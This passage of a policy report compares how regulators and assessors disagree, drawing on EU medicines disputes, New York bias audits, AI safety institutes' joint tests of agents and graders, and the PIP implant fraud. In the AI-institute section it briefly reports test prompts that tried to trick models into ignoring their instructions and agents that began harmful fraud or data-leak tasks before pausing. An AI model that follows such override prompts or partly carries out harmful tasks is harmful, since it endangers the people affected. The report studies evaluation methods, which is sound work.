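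The sample was poor because the European generics association declined to take part, even though generics made up most applications. Ebbers and colleagues point out that 4.8% of the surveyed applications led to a dispute, close to the 3.6% in the official records, but that comparison is based on ten cases. A better check is a separate study of decentralised applications filed in the Netherlands, 9.8% of which failed.

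Companies can also leave out a country that they expect to object. Among disputed applications, those that failed involved a median of 5.5 other countries, against 8 for those that succeeded. This is surprising, because each additional country should add a chance of an objection that blocks approval. Ebbers and colleagues suggest that companies with doubtful applications chose their countries strategically, which would mean that some of the agencies most likely to disagree never reviewed those applications.

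The agencies that did see it may have deferred to the reference member state. They start from its finished report and positive conclusion, may have few staff to check the report, and need a serious public health reason to object. If eight agencies received each report and objected independently and equally often, a dispute rate of 3.6% would mean that each objected to only about one application in 220. Agencies may really agree that often, especially about generics, but they would probably disagree more if each assessed the full file without seeing another's conclusion.

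### Disputes since 2013

Arbitration has become rare. Ebbers and colleagues found 105 arbitrations over eight years, or about 13 a year. EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* lists only one for 2025, the Melatomed case.

That count excludes disputes that the coordination group settled itself, which used to be the large majority. HMA's *CMDh Reports*, a page run by the network of national agencies, lists a summary of the group's activities for every year up to 2024. The drop in arbitrations fits the earlier decline in disputes, but it could also be because agencies now negotiate better or companies give up sooner.

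### Different warnings about the same medicine

Agencies that accept the same approval can later treat the medicine differently. In *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications*, Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues (2014) examined 185 new medicines that the EU authorised centrally between 2001 and 2010. They searched the websites of the French, Dutch, Spanish and British agencies for market withdrawals and for letters warning doctors about safety problems.

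Between them, the four agencies published 95 separate warnings and withdrawals, covering 53 of the medicines. Only 20 of the 95 were published by all four agencies, and 16 were published by just one. France and the Netherlands matched on 73% of them, but France and Spain matched on 33%. When at least two agencies published the same warning, the median gap between the first and last publication was 13 days.

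Much of the difference came from Spain, which had published something about 21 of the medicines, compared with 50 for France. The Spanish agency may have judged fewer risks worth a letter, or it may have sent letters without posting them online. The 95 cases leave out those where all four agencies published nothing, which makes agreement look lower than it was. Across all 185 medicines, France and Spain agreed 83% of the time on whether to publish a warning.

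Even so, the differences are large, given that the medicines had passed a single central assessment. Agencies differed in how they responded to new safety information, much as they did in 2021, when some countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine and others kept using it. Evidently, countries that share an approval may still respond differently when problems appear later.

Product information can also differ. *The Quality and Reliability of Information in the Summaries of Product Characteristics* reports that more than 60% of the 31 medicines analysed had critical differences between the information for the original product and for its generics. The documents varied from country to country too. Most of the comparison is between manufacturers' products, so it is weak evidence of how often two agencies would approve different text for the same product.

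Under EU law, EMA can harmonise a medicine's approved uses, contraindications or doses where countries have made different decisions over the years. It does this through an Article 30 referral, described in EMA's *Referral procedures*. Somebody has to request the referral, though, and EMA's list for 2025 contains none of this type.

### How notified bodies compare

Medicines agencies see one another's reports before they authorise a medicine, and if one agency objects, they must reach a common answer. Notified bodies don't see one another's files and have no procedure for objecting to one another's certificates.

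A dispute like the one over Melatomed could easily arise in AI. For example, two notified bodies could disagree about the chest-scan tool that does worse on images from older scanners. Sweden's doubts about Melatomed went to a committee, which publicly explained its answer. The company with the chest-scan tool would take it to only one notified body, and nobody would learn the other's opinion.

So the low number of visible disputes between notified bodies is no evidence that they agree. The medicines figures can't be used directly to estimate how often they disagree, because agencies could object only over serious risks and most of the files were for generics. An AI system whose accuracy has to be "appropriate" is more like a medicine with a full set of new data, and agencies disputed one in ten applications for medicines of that kind. The rate for notified bodies could well be higher, since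 they would reach their decisions separately, without another body's report to start from.

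## Do assessors of AI systems already disagree?

Assessors of AI systems already disagree, sometimes about the same material. Notified bodies have not yet begun to apply the AI Act's high-risk requirements, so the best evidence comes from a New York City law on hiring software and from joint tests by government AI institutes. This evidence is good for identifying what makes assessments differ, but weaker for estimating how often two independent assessors would reach opposite verdicts.

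### Two reviews of the same hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how well New York City was enforcing Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. City staff had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors'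 independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out bias audits under the law.

Both teams applied the same law to the same companies' published audits but followed different procedures. DLA Piper reports that city staff had not used the department's enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, see the difference as a sign of gaps in the city's review criteria. Both explanations could be true, but the unused workbook is more worrying because written criteria can't make reviewers consistent if the reviewers don't use them.

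The figures don't show how often the teams disagreed, because 17 is the number of problems, not companies. The teams disagreed about roughly half of the 32 companies if each problem was at a different one, but about far fewer if a few badly done audits accounted for most of the problems.

Nobody has settled which team was right. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to fully investigate all the potential violations, though it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. The state's auditors were checking the department's work, so they had a reason to look hard for anything it had missed.

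### Eleven auditors and one formula

City and state staff were reading private auditors' documents about the software. The auditors all had to calculate the same statistic, but they did it in different ways.

For software that selects applicants, the law requires two figures for each group. The *selection rate* is the share of the group's applicants whom the software advances, and the *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no pass mark, but as a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

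In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 of these audits by 11 auditors, all they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The law defines the ratios so that none can be higher than 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison.

That choice can move a tool across the 0.8 threshold. Suppose the software advances 60% of a very small group, 50% of the largest group and 42% of a third. An auditor who compares the third group with the small one gets a ratio of 0.70. An auditor who leaves out the small group, because its rate depends on a handful of people, compares the third group with the largest and gets 0.84.

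Auditors also used different data. Three-quarters of the audit reports used real applicants' records, while 16% used test data, which the law allows when real records are too few. In one case the test data were randomly generated scores for invented applicants. In another, every group had the same selection rate. Neither dataset would reveal much about how the software treats people, and an auditor with real records could easily have reached a different result.

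Even real records had large gaps, with the race or sex of some applicants unknown in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group. Say 45 of a group's 100 known applicants advance, and the most selected group's rate is 50%. The ratio of the two rates is 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown race all belong to the group, its selection rate could be from 30% (45 of 150, if none of them advance) to 63% (95 of 150, if all of them do), and its ratio from 0.6 to 1.27.

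Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. An auditor who ignores the gaps and one who accounts for them could therefore describe the same tool very differently.

One auditor went beyond reporting statistics and declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or employers may have dropped tools that failed and so had nothing to publish.

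Much of this variety comes from the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For example, the criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) come partly from the text of the law and partly from the auditors' own experience. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list impact ratios, the choice of metrics and the reliability of data among the problems their audit firm met when it tried to automate these audits.

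These findings don't show how often auditors disagree about the same tool, because the auditors were mostly testing different tools for different employers. Gerchick and colleagues found 13 audit reports from 2023 that had a successor in 2024, but almost all the successors came from the auditor that wrote the earlier report, so the records offer few chances to compare two auditors on one tool.

Some of the apparent agreement is also misleading. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue's hiring tools that shared many identical figures, probably because they drew on the same analysis by DCI Consulting Group. Counting them as four separate assessments would make one auditor's work look like agreement among several.

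### What changes the result when the model stays the same

Government AI institutes have come closer to a controlled experiment. Their international network, founded as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has published three joint testing exercises. In the pilot, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B on the same three sets of questions, using two testing platforms. They recorded their settings to discuss how differences in method affected the results. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* says the aim was to learn about the process of joint testing, not to produce new results.

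The third exercise gives much more detail on which choices matter. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two open models as hacking *agents*, which work through a task in steps and can use software tools (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The report calls the models Model E and Model F. The tasks came from two public collections, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks, which proved much easier).

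All three teams started from the same settings. The agent had ten tries at each task, the same tools, and a limit of 2.5 million *tokens* (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The teams then changed one setting at a time. The table shows average success rates with different tasks and different instructions.

| Tasks and instructions | Model E | Model F |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intercode, original instructions | 67.5% | 56.5% |
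| Intercode, with added reasoning instructions | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| Intercode, step-by-step reasoning with one example | 62.8% | 50.8% |
| Cybench, original instructions | 10.5% | 8.2% |

The choice of tasks mattered far more than anything else. An assessor who used only Intercode would think Model E was fairly good at hacking, while one who used only Cybench would think it was poor at it.

Changing the instructions lowered Model E's score on Intercode by about five percentage points. A statistical analysis of all the variations together found no significant effect from the instructions, but even a small shift can matter near a threshold. An assessor who treated 65% as the danger level would flag Model E with the original instructions and clear it with either alternative.

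*Temperature*, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, affected the two models differently. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F was much less sensitive. Seah and colleagues suggest that other settings were already limiting Model F's randomness. In a separate test of a different model on fraud and data leaks, the Korean institute found that temperature had no significant effect. Because the effect varies, assessors have no general correction for differences in temperature.

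Taking away a tool had less effect than one might expect, because the agents found ways around it. When they lost their Python tool, they ran Python from the command line instead. But on Intercode this workaround increased Model E's token use 13-fold and Model F's 120-fold, so the missing tool might have changed the results under a much tighter token limit. Raising the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made almost no difference.

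Much of the variation was due to chance. Model F succeeded on some tries and failed on others in 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E did so in 39. If an agent succeeds on 30% of its tries at a task, two assessors who each let it try once will disagree 42% of the time. If each allows ten tries and counts a single success as enough, each has a 97% chance of recording a success, so they will nearly always agree. Both assessors therefore have to use the same counting rule. An assessor looking for dangerous abilities may reasonably care about one success in ten tries, while an assessor checking reliability would care about the nine failures.

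Some failures were largely due to faults in the tests. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the records found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's, though a more capable agent might have solved those tasks anyway. An assessor who excludes faulty tasks will report a higher success rate than one who keeps them.

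### When graders read the same answers

The institutes also compared how people and AI models graded the same outputs. This is a cleaner test of disagreement because the evidence is identical for both.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which Singapore led tests of two models in ten languages. The prompts asked for help with things like crime, invasions of privacy and copyright violations, or tried to trick the models into ignoring their instructions. People and an AI judge each decided whether the responses were acceptable. Their verdicts differed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the languages.

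The AI judge and the human grader disagreed most often about responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The AI judge accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, while the human grader thought that the tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

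AI judges and people disagreed more often in the third exercise, which also tested agents on fraud and leaks of private information. Each model had 156 tasks per language, and two AI judges graded the results alongside people. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human grader in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. The tasks and models had changed since the second exercise, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an agent's behaviour is probably harder to grade. Some agents started a harmful task, then paused to ask a question. Human graders failed them because they had partly complied, while some AI judges passed them because they had not finished.

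Usually the AI judges were more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin. Chance alone wouldn't produce such a consistent tilt.

Human graders were not fully reliable either. Seah and colleagues report that one grader might see harm in a record where another saw none, and that some graders always chose pass or fail while others more readily marked a case as impossible to judge. Graders also disagreed about the tasks, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In the second exercise, graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

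Differences in national law also complicated the testing. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's work. The Canadian institute, which graded the Cantonese responses, pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was not an offence there. Notified bodies apply the same AI Act, but a system's output may be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another.

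Institutes working alone would probably disagree more than these exercises suggest, because the participants agreed in advance on tasks, settings and grading guides, and separate assessors would differ on these choices. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced each member's role and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. A report that lists nine participants therefore does not contain nine independent assessments. Kenya's institute, for instance, wrote new fraud tasks and graded outputs in the third exercise, but has no documented part in running the models.

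### Medical AI

Makers of similar chest-scan tools could place them in different risk classes, because the MDR's rule is open to dispute. But different classes would not prove that the tools' notified bodies disagreed, because the class depends on what the manufacturer says the product is for. One tool may only move urgent scans up a radiologist's list, for example, while another marks tumours.

New York has a similar problem with scope, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found only 13 bias audit reports, but the researchers could not tell from this how many employers were breaking the law and how many had concluded that it did not apply to them.

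Notified bodies share a questionnaire on AI in medical devices, which should make their questions more alike, but each body must still decide which answers are good enough.

Some assessors are also starting to use AI in their own work. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* describes a panel on how notified bodies and manufacturers use AI, held at a conference in Barcelona in November 2026. Speakers in another session warned against relying on AI too much, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

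If several notified bodies used the same model to review files, their verdicts would probably become more alike, but they would also tend to miss the same flaws. The judges in the institutes' exercises were lenient, which suggests that these errors could lean towards false approvals. But those judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are much more capable. Reading a technical file is also a different task from grading an agent, so the error rates from the exercises shouldn't be used to predict errors in file review.

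### Is AI harder to judge consistently than a hip implant?

Developers can update AI software every month, whereas a hip implant stays the same after it leaves the factory. If one assessor tests an AI product in March and another tests it in June, they may be testing different versions without realising it. Gerchick and colleagues had this problem when they compared New York audits from 2023 and 2024. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a result had changed because the tool had changed. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but assessors could disagree about which updates are substantial.

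Test results for AI also depend heavily on the cases in the test. Laboratories can put two artificial hips through the same standard wear test, but there is no equally accepted set of chest scans for testing AI that represents every hospital.

Assessors can agree on every number and still disagree about whether a system is fair. For example, hiring software might assess 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 suitable applicants in one and 30 in the other, and advance exactly those 80 people. An auditor who compares error rates would find no errors in either group, while one who compares selection rates would find an impact ratio of 0.6, below the 0.8 threshold. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists uncertainty about which fairness measure fits the context among the obstacles auditors often meet.

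AI systems are much easier to retest than hip implants because an assessor can repeat a test on an exact copy. A wear test wears out the implant, and surgeons can't put the same implant into the same patient twice. Two assessors with the same version of a program, the same test cases and the same settings should get nearly identical outputs, especially if they turn off randomness or hold it constant. Any remaining disagreement must then come from how they judge those outputs.

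Detailed records make this easier still. In the hacking tests, researchers worked out the results for much smaller token limits without running the agents again, by counting a success in the existing records only if the agent had finished within the smaller limit. Similarly, an assessor who suspects a task is faulty can read what the agent did, remove the task and recalculate the score.

All this depends on both assessors having the same version. If a developer offers its system only through its own servers, it can change the model between two tests, and the assessors may blame each other's methods for the difference in results. To rule that out, the developer would have to keep one copy unchanged and give both assessors access to it.

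## How do split verdicts affect safety?

A split verdict is a safety problem mainly because a developer needs only one approval, and another assessor's refusal doesn't cancel it. When applicants know which assessor is most lenient and can get it to take their case, that assessor effectively sets the standard for the whole market, however strict the others are.

*Europeans are left to their own devices* reports that Jeffrey Shuren, then head of device regulation at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), criticized the European system to Congress. He said manufacturers could pick whichever notified body they expected to apply the least stringent checks.

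### Ten assessors and one unsafe system

The numbers in this model are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real notified bodies. A developer has an unsafe system and can take it to any of ten assessors. One would approve it with probability 0.5, and each of the other nine with probability 0.05.

If an official assigned the system to an assessor at random, the chance of a false approval would be (0.5 + 9 × 0.05) / 10, or 9.5%. If the developer knows which assessor is lenient and chooses that one, the chance is 50%, more than five times as high, even though every assessor behaves as before.

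Not every developer would know which assessor is lenient, or want to exploit the leniency. If a fifth of those with unsafe systems chose the lenient assessor and the rest chose at random, the overall rate would be 17.6%. Developers who believe their systems are safe also have less reason to seek a lenient assessor, and that assessor may have no room for more clients.

In this model, improving the strict assessors helps little. If all nine halve their error rate to 2.5%, false approvals under random assignment fall from 9.5% to 7.25%, but a developer who chooses the lenient assessor still has a 50% chance of a false approval. Bringing the lenient assessor to the others' original error rate would cut that chance to 5%.

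### Trying again after a refusal

A developer who doesn't know which assessors are lenient can still gain by applying to several. If each of *n* assessors independently approves an unsafe system with probability *p*, the chance that all of them refuse it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one approval is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.1 and five assessors, that is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

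Assessors are unlikely to be independent, because they share training, guidance and test methods and so will miss some of the same flaws. Suppose 5 of every 100 unsafe systems have a flaw that every assessor misses, and each assessor also passes 5 of the other 95 by chance, so that each approves 10 in 100. Trying five assessors would then get about 28 of the 100 approved, rather than the 41 expected if their errors were independent, because extra tries make no difference to the 5 systems that every assessor passes. If all the errors were shared, the figure would stay at 10 however many assessors were tried.

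The formula assumes that the developer submits the same system each time. But a refusal usually comes with reasons. If the developer uses them to fix the flaw, the system is safer and a later approval is not an error. A developer who only rewrites the file to hide the flaw could have a better chance of approval than the formula gives.

### What if two assessors had to approve?

Requiring two approvals lets through fewer unsafe systems but also blocks more safe ones. If each assessor wrongly approves 10% of unsafe systems, and they err independently, both will approve only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If each also wrongly refuses 10% of safe systems, both will approve only 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9), so false refusals rise from 10% to 19%.

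The table applies these error rates to 1,000 systems, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. It also includes a rule that a third assessor decides whenever the first two disagree.

| Rule | Unsafe systems approved (of 100) | Safe systems refused (of 900) |
|---|---:|---:|
| One assessor, one try | 10 | 90 |
| Up to five tries, one approval is enough | 41 | almost none |
| Two assessors must both approve | 1 | 171 |
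| Third assessor decides if two disagree | 3 | 25 |

Compared with a single assessor, the two-approval rule keeps 9 more unsafe systems off the market and refuses 81 more safe ones. All else being equal, the rule is worth having when one false approval does more than nine times as much harm as one false refusal. That could easily be true of an implant that surgeons can't safely remove, but less clearly of software that a hospital can switch off within hours. Even so, such software may already have affected thousands of patients.

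Calling in a third assessor reduces both kinds of error, but every developer pays for two assessments and 18% pay for three. The extra assessments could also lengthen the wait for a certificate, which is already more than a year at most notified bodies.

Shared blind spots weaken both rules. In the earlier example, where all assessors miss the flaw in 5 of every 100 unsafe systems, requiring two approvals would still let through about 5, rather than the 1 expected if assessors' errors were independent. Correlated errors make a second opinion less useful, although they also make repeated applications less dangerous.

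### The cost of refusing useful systems

False refusals harm people too, but the victims are harder to identify. When a hospital can't buy a chest-scan tool that would have caught tumours radiologists miss, patients lose the chance to have those tumours found, and there is no recall notice to record the loss. A delay in approval has the same effect while it lasts.

Europe and the United States allow a rough comparison, because many devices reach the two markets years apart. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined 27 heart devices with new CE markings and found that only seven also had FDA approval, with a gap of three to seven years between the two approvals. According to *Approval Lag for Ablation Catheters*, one freezing catheter used to treat irregular heartbeats was approved in the EU in April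 2003 and in the US in December 2010. These gaps include the time companies took to run trials or decide whether to apply, so the regulator's review accounts for only part of them.

In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) tried to weigh the benefits of testing against the harms of delay. They used monthly hospital data from 2004 to 2013 on coronary stents, the small tubes that hold narrowed heart arteries open. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

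European doctors also knew less about the stents they were implanting. Companies had published a clinical trial for 20% of the stents sold only in the EU, compared with 85% of those with FDA approval. The published trials of EU-only stents were also smaller, averaging 280 patients, while those of FDA-approved stents averaged 1,313.

In Grennan and Town's economic model, the best policy was to require trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than the EU's. That would have raised the total benefit to European patients and manufacturers by up to 3–7%, after accounting for later access and the cost of the trials. The US requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy.

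So for stents, the benefits of stricter testing outweighed the harm from delay. But both regions already required evidence of safety, and the study measured the value of extra evidence that a stent works well, so it offers little evidence about the effects of an assessor that lets dangerous products through. The best length of trial also depended on the alternatives, because patients lose little by waiting for a new stent when doctors already have good ones. By the same reasoning, delaying a scan-reading tool would do more harm in a hospital where scans go unread for weeks than in one with plenty of radiologists.

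### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of a notified body involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times. In 2004, after breast implants had moved into the top risk class, it also examined and certified the design of PIP's silicone implants. The design file named a gel made by Nusil. PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases.

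TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach, Le Quotidien du Médecin reports. Its auditors checked procedures and documents, including those of the purchasing department. A commercial court in Toulon found that they had never taken an implant from the production line for analysis and had told PIP's management in advance that they were coming. PIP hid its home-made gel during the annual visits.

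PIP's purchasing records showed that in 2004 it bought no Nusil gel, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it.

Inspectors from the French medicines agency discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then PIP had sold nearly a million of the implants worldwide, and there were an estimated 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America. More than half of the 30,000 French women with the implants had them removed. About 7,500 had experienced a problem such as a leak, an infection or inflammation.

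The courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault. A French court found it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). Meanwhile a German patient, Mrs Schmitt, was claiming €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone, as a case summary by Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, explains.

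Her claim reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The law firm Bristows adds that the directive itself gave patients no direct or unrestricted claim against a notified body.

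In 2018, the Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 decision. It reasoned that the auditors should have investigated further because they said they had checked PIP's raw material records (Jones Day, *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies*, 2019).

A second group of cases produced the largest award. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) announced provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women. The judges held that comparing gel purchases with production would have shown an obvious mismatch over several years, and that this called for unannounced visits, which would have exposed the fraud.

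In 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties, but rejected the period for which the appeal court had held it liable. That court had blamed it for CE markings from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the mismatch at an audit in November 2004. The remaining questions went to a court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 that the certifier could be liable.

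TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that the company's role was to verify PIP's procedures and not to test implants, that PIP systematically concealed the evidence, and that the criminal courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud. In court, the company also argued that matching purchases to production was complicated and made sense only if there was already cause for suspicion. That argument is weakest for 2004, when PIP bought none of the gel.

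The PIP case is much better evidence of weak assessment than of disagreement. TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body for more than twelve years, so there is no second European verdict to compare with its own. Another body that relied on announced visits and paperwork could well have missed the fraud too, and holding all notified bodies to that same standard would have protected nobody. The MDR now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, which addresses that weakness more directly than consistency would.

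An AI developer could commit a similar fraud by submitting one model for assessment and selling a cheaper one. The swap should be easier to detect than a change of gel because an assessor can compare the files, but only if it can obtain the version customers use.

### Recalls in Europe and the United States

Comparing recall rates by notified body would directly test whether lenient bodies endanger patients. No such study appears to exist, and the data are hard to get. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) reports that when researchers asked the makers of 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in the UK for details, including which body had approved the device, only four manufacturers provided them.

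Researchers have instead compared Europe with the United States, where a single public agency makes the decisions. In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) followed 309 new heart, bone and joint, and nerve or brain devices that received a CE marking between 2005 and 2010. They searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

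| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
|---|---:|---:|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| With a safety alert or recall | 62 | 11 |
| Share | 27% | 14% |

After adjusting for time, type of device, regulatory pathway and company size, Hwang and colleagues found that devices approved first in the EU had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls of those approved first in the US (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The interval is wide because so few US-first devices had problems. For recalls alone, the rate was 4.6 times as high, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

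The difference is large, but several things besides lenient assessment could have contributed to it. Companies may launch their newest and least tested designs in Europe, and those would have more problems wherever they were launched. The EU-first group also includes 103 devices that had no US approval. The FDA may have rejected some of them, and the makers of others may never have applied.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Somebody has to notice and report a fault before a recall can follow, and doctors have more chances to notice faults in widely used devices. Riskier devices also get recalled more often, even when the review is strict. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* found that devices that had gone through the FDA's most demanding review had 2.7 times the recall rate of those cleared by a lighter route, probably because the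 demanding review is for high-risk devices. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that Europe's lead was only one month for devices on the lighter route but 36 months for new devices that needed full review, so the EU-first group may have contained more of the risky ones. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for the pathway, but devices on the same pathway can still differ in risk.

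A newer study, *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the type of device does matter. It covered 230 devices that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023. Manufacturers later recalled 31.5% of those launched abroad first and 19.6% of those launched first in the US. All 230 had passed the FDA's full review, so lower European standards can't fully explain the difference. The devices launched abroad first were more often implants (75% against 50%). US-first launches also became more common over the period, so many of those devices had less time to be recalled. Only nine US-first devices were recalled, so the difference may also be partly due to chance.

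Other evidence points the other way. Kramer and colleagues review a study, paid for by the US device industry, that estimated about 105 high-risk recalls in the EU from 2005 to 2009, similar to the US total even though the EU approved more devices. The study scaled up notices from a few countries, and Europe had no central reporting system, so the estimate may have missed many problems. The review also covers seven devices that the FDA rejected for reasons that included missing data and a failure to show benefit. Five of them had gained approval in the EU, and the consultant who studied them found no safety problems reported in France, Germany or the UK. Five devices prove little, but they suggest that a split verdict doesn't always mean the approval was dangerous.

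There is fairly good evidence that devices launched first in Europe had more safety problems, but weaker evidence that European assessment caused them. Even a clear causal effect would not show that differences between notified bodies were to blame, because the same gap could have appeared if every notified body had followed European law perfectly. The FDA required proof that high-risk devices were effective as well as safe, while EU law asked for less. This legal difference is the easiest of the possible explanations to document. For example, *Medical Implants* (Heneghan, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) reports that a device used during artery surgery entered the EU on a study of 22 patients with no control group, while the FDA demanded a randomised trial with 800.

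These comparisons also mostly cover the rules before the MDR. *Recent regulatory developments in EU Medical Device Regulation* reports that market approvals have since shifted towards the US, so a repeat of Hwang's study might find different kinds of devices in each group.

### Can varied assessors catch more faults?

One argument for differences is that assessors with different backgrounds notice different things. A body with long experience of clinical trials might find a weakness in the evidence for a chest-scan tool, while one that specialises in software might find a security hole. If every assessor worked the same way, a flaw that one missed would get past all of them.

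The effect of split verdicts on safety depends on how many assessors examine each system. In a simple example, half of all unsafe systems have a data flaw and the other half have a security flaw. Assessor A always catches data flaws but never security flaws, and Assessor B does the opposite.

Having assessors who miss different flaws improves safety if both must approve a system, but can reduce it if developers can choose between them. If both must approve, no unsafe system gets through, whereas two assessors like A would pass every system with a security flaw, which is half of the unsafe systems. But if one approval is enough and developers know their own system's weakness, each will go to the assessor who can't see it, and every unsafe system will pass, compared with only half if both assessors were like A.

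If developers choose an assessor at random and need only one approval, half the unsafe systems pass whether or not the assessors are alike, but variety changes which ones pass. If the assessors were identical, a single type of flaw could spread through the entire market. Varied assessors would stop some cases of it, and regulators could compare their results to learn which methods work.

Variety can also help after approval if assessors or users learn what others have found. The CoStar, a drug-releasing coronary stent, gained EU approval in 2006. Heneghan and colleagues report that in 2007 a major trial failed to show the main benefit being tested, and the company dropped its US application and stopped selling the stent in Europe. In 2010, the manufacturer of a lung sealant sold in the EU since 2007 recalled it worldwide after a study for the FDA produced unexpected results. In both cases,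 European patients benefited from evidence companies had gathered for a stricter assessor elsewhere.

Grennan and Town found signs of the same effect across the stent market. When a stent entered a US trial, its use in Europe became steadier and rose over time, which suggests European doctors were learning from the results. They estimate that if the US had tested stents only as much as the EU did, the benefit to Europe would have been 6.4% lower.

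That benefit depends on the findings reaching people who can act on them. In the PIP litigation, the appeal court noted that the US authorities had refused to authorise PIP implants in May 2000, but that nobody had told TÜV Rheinland. The refusal came two years before PIP changed the gel, so it could not have revealed the fraud, but knowing about it might have led the auditors to look harder at the company.

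## Do developers choose the most lenient assessor?

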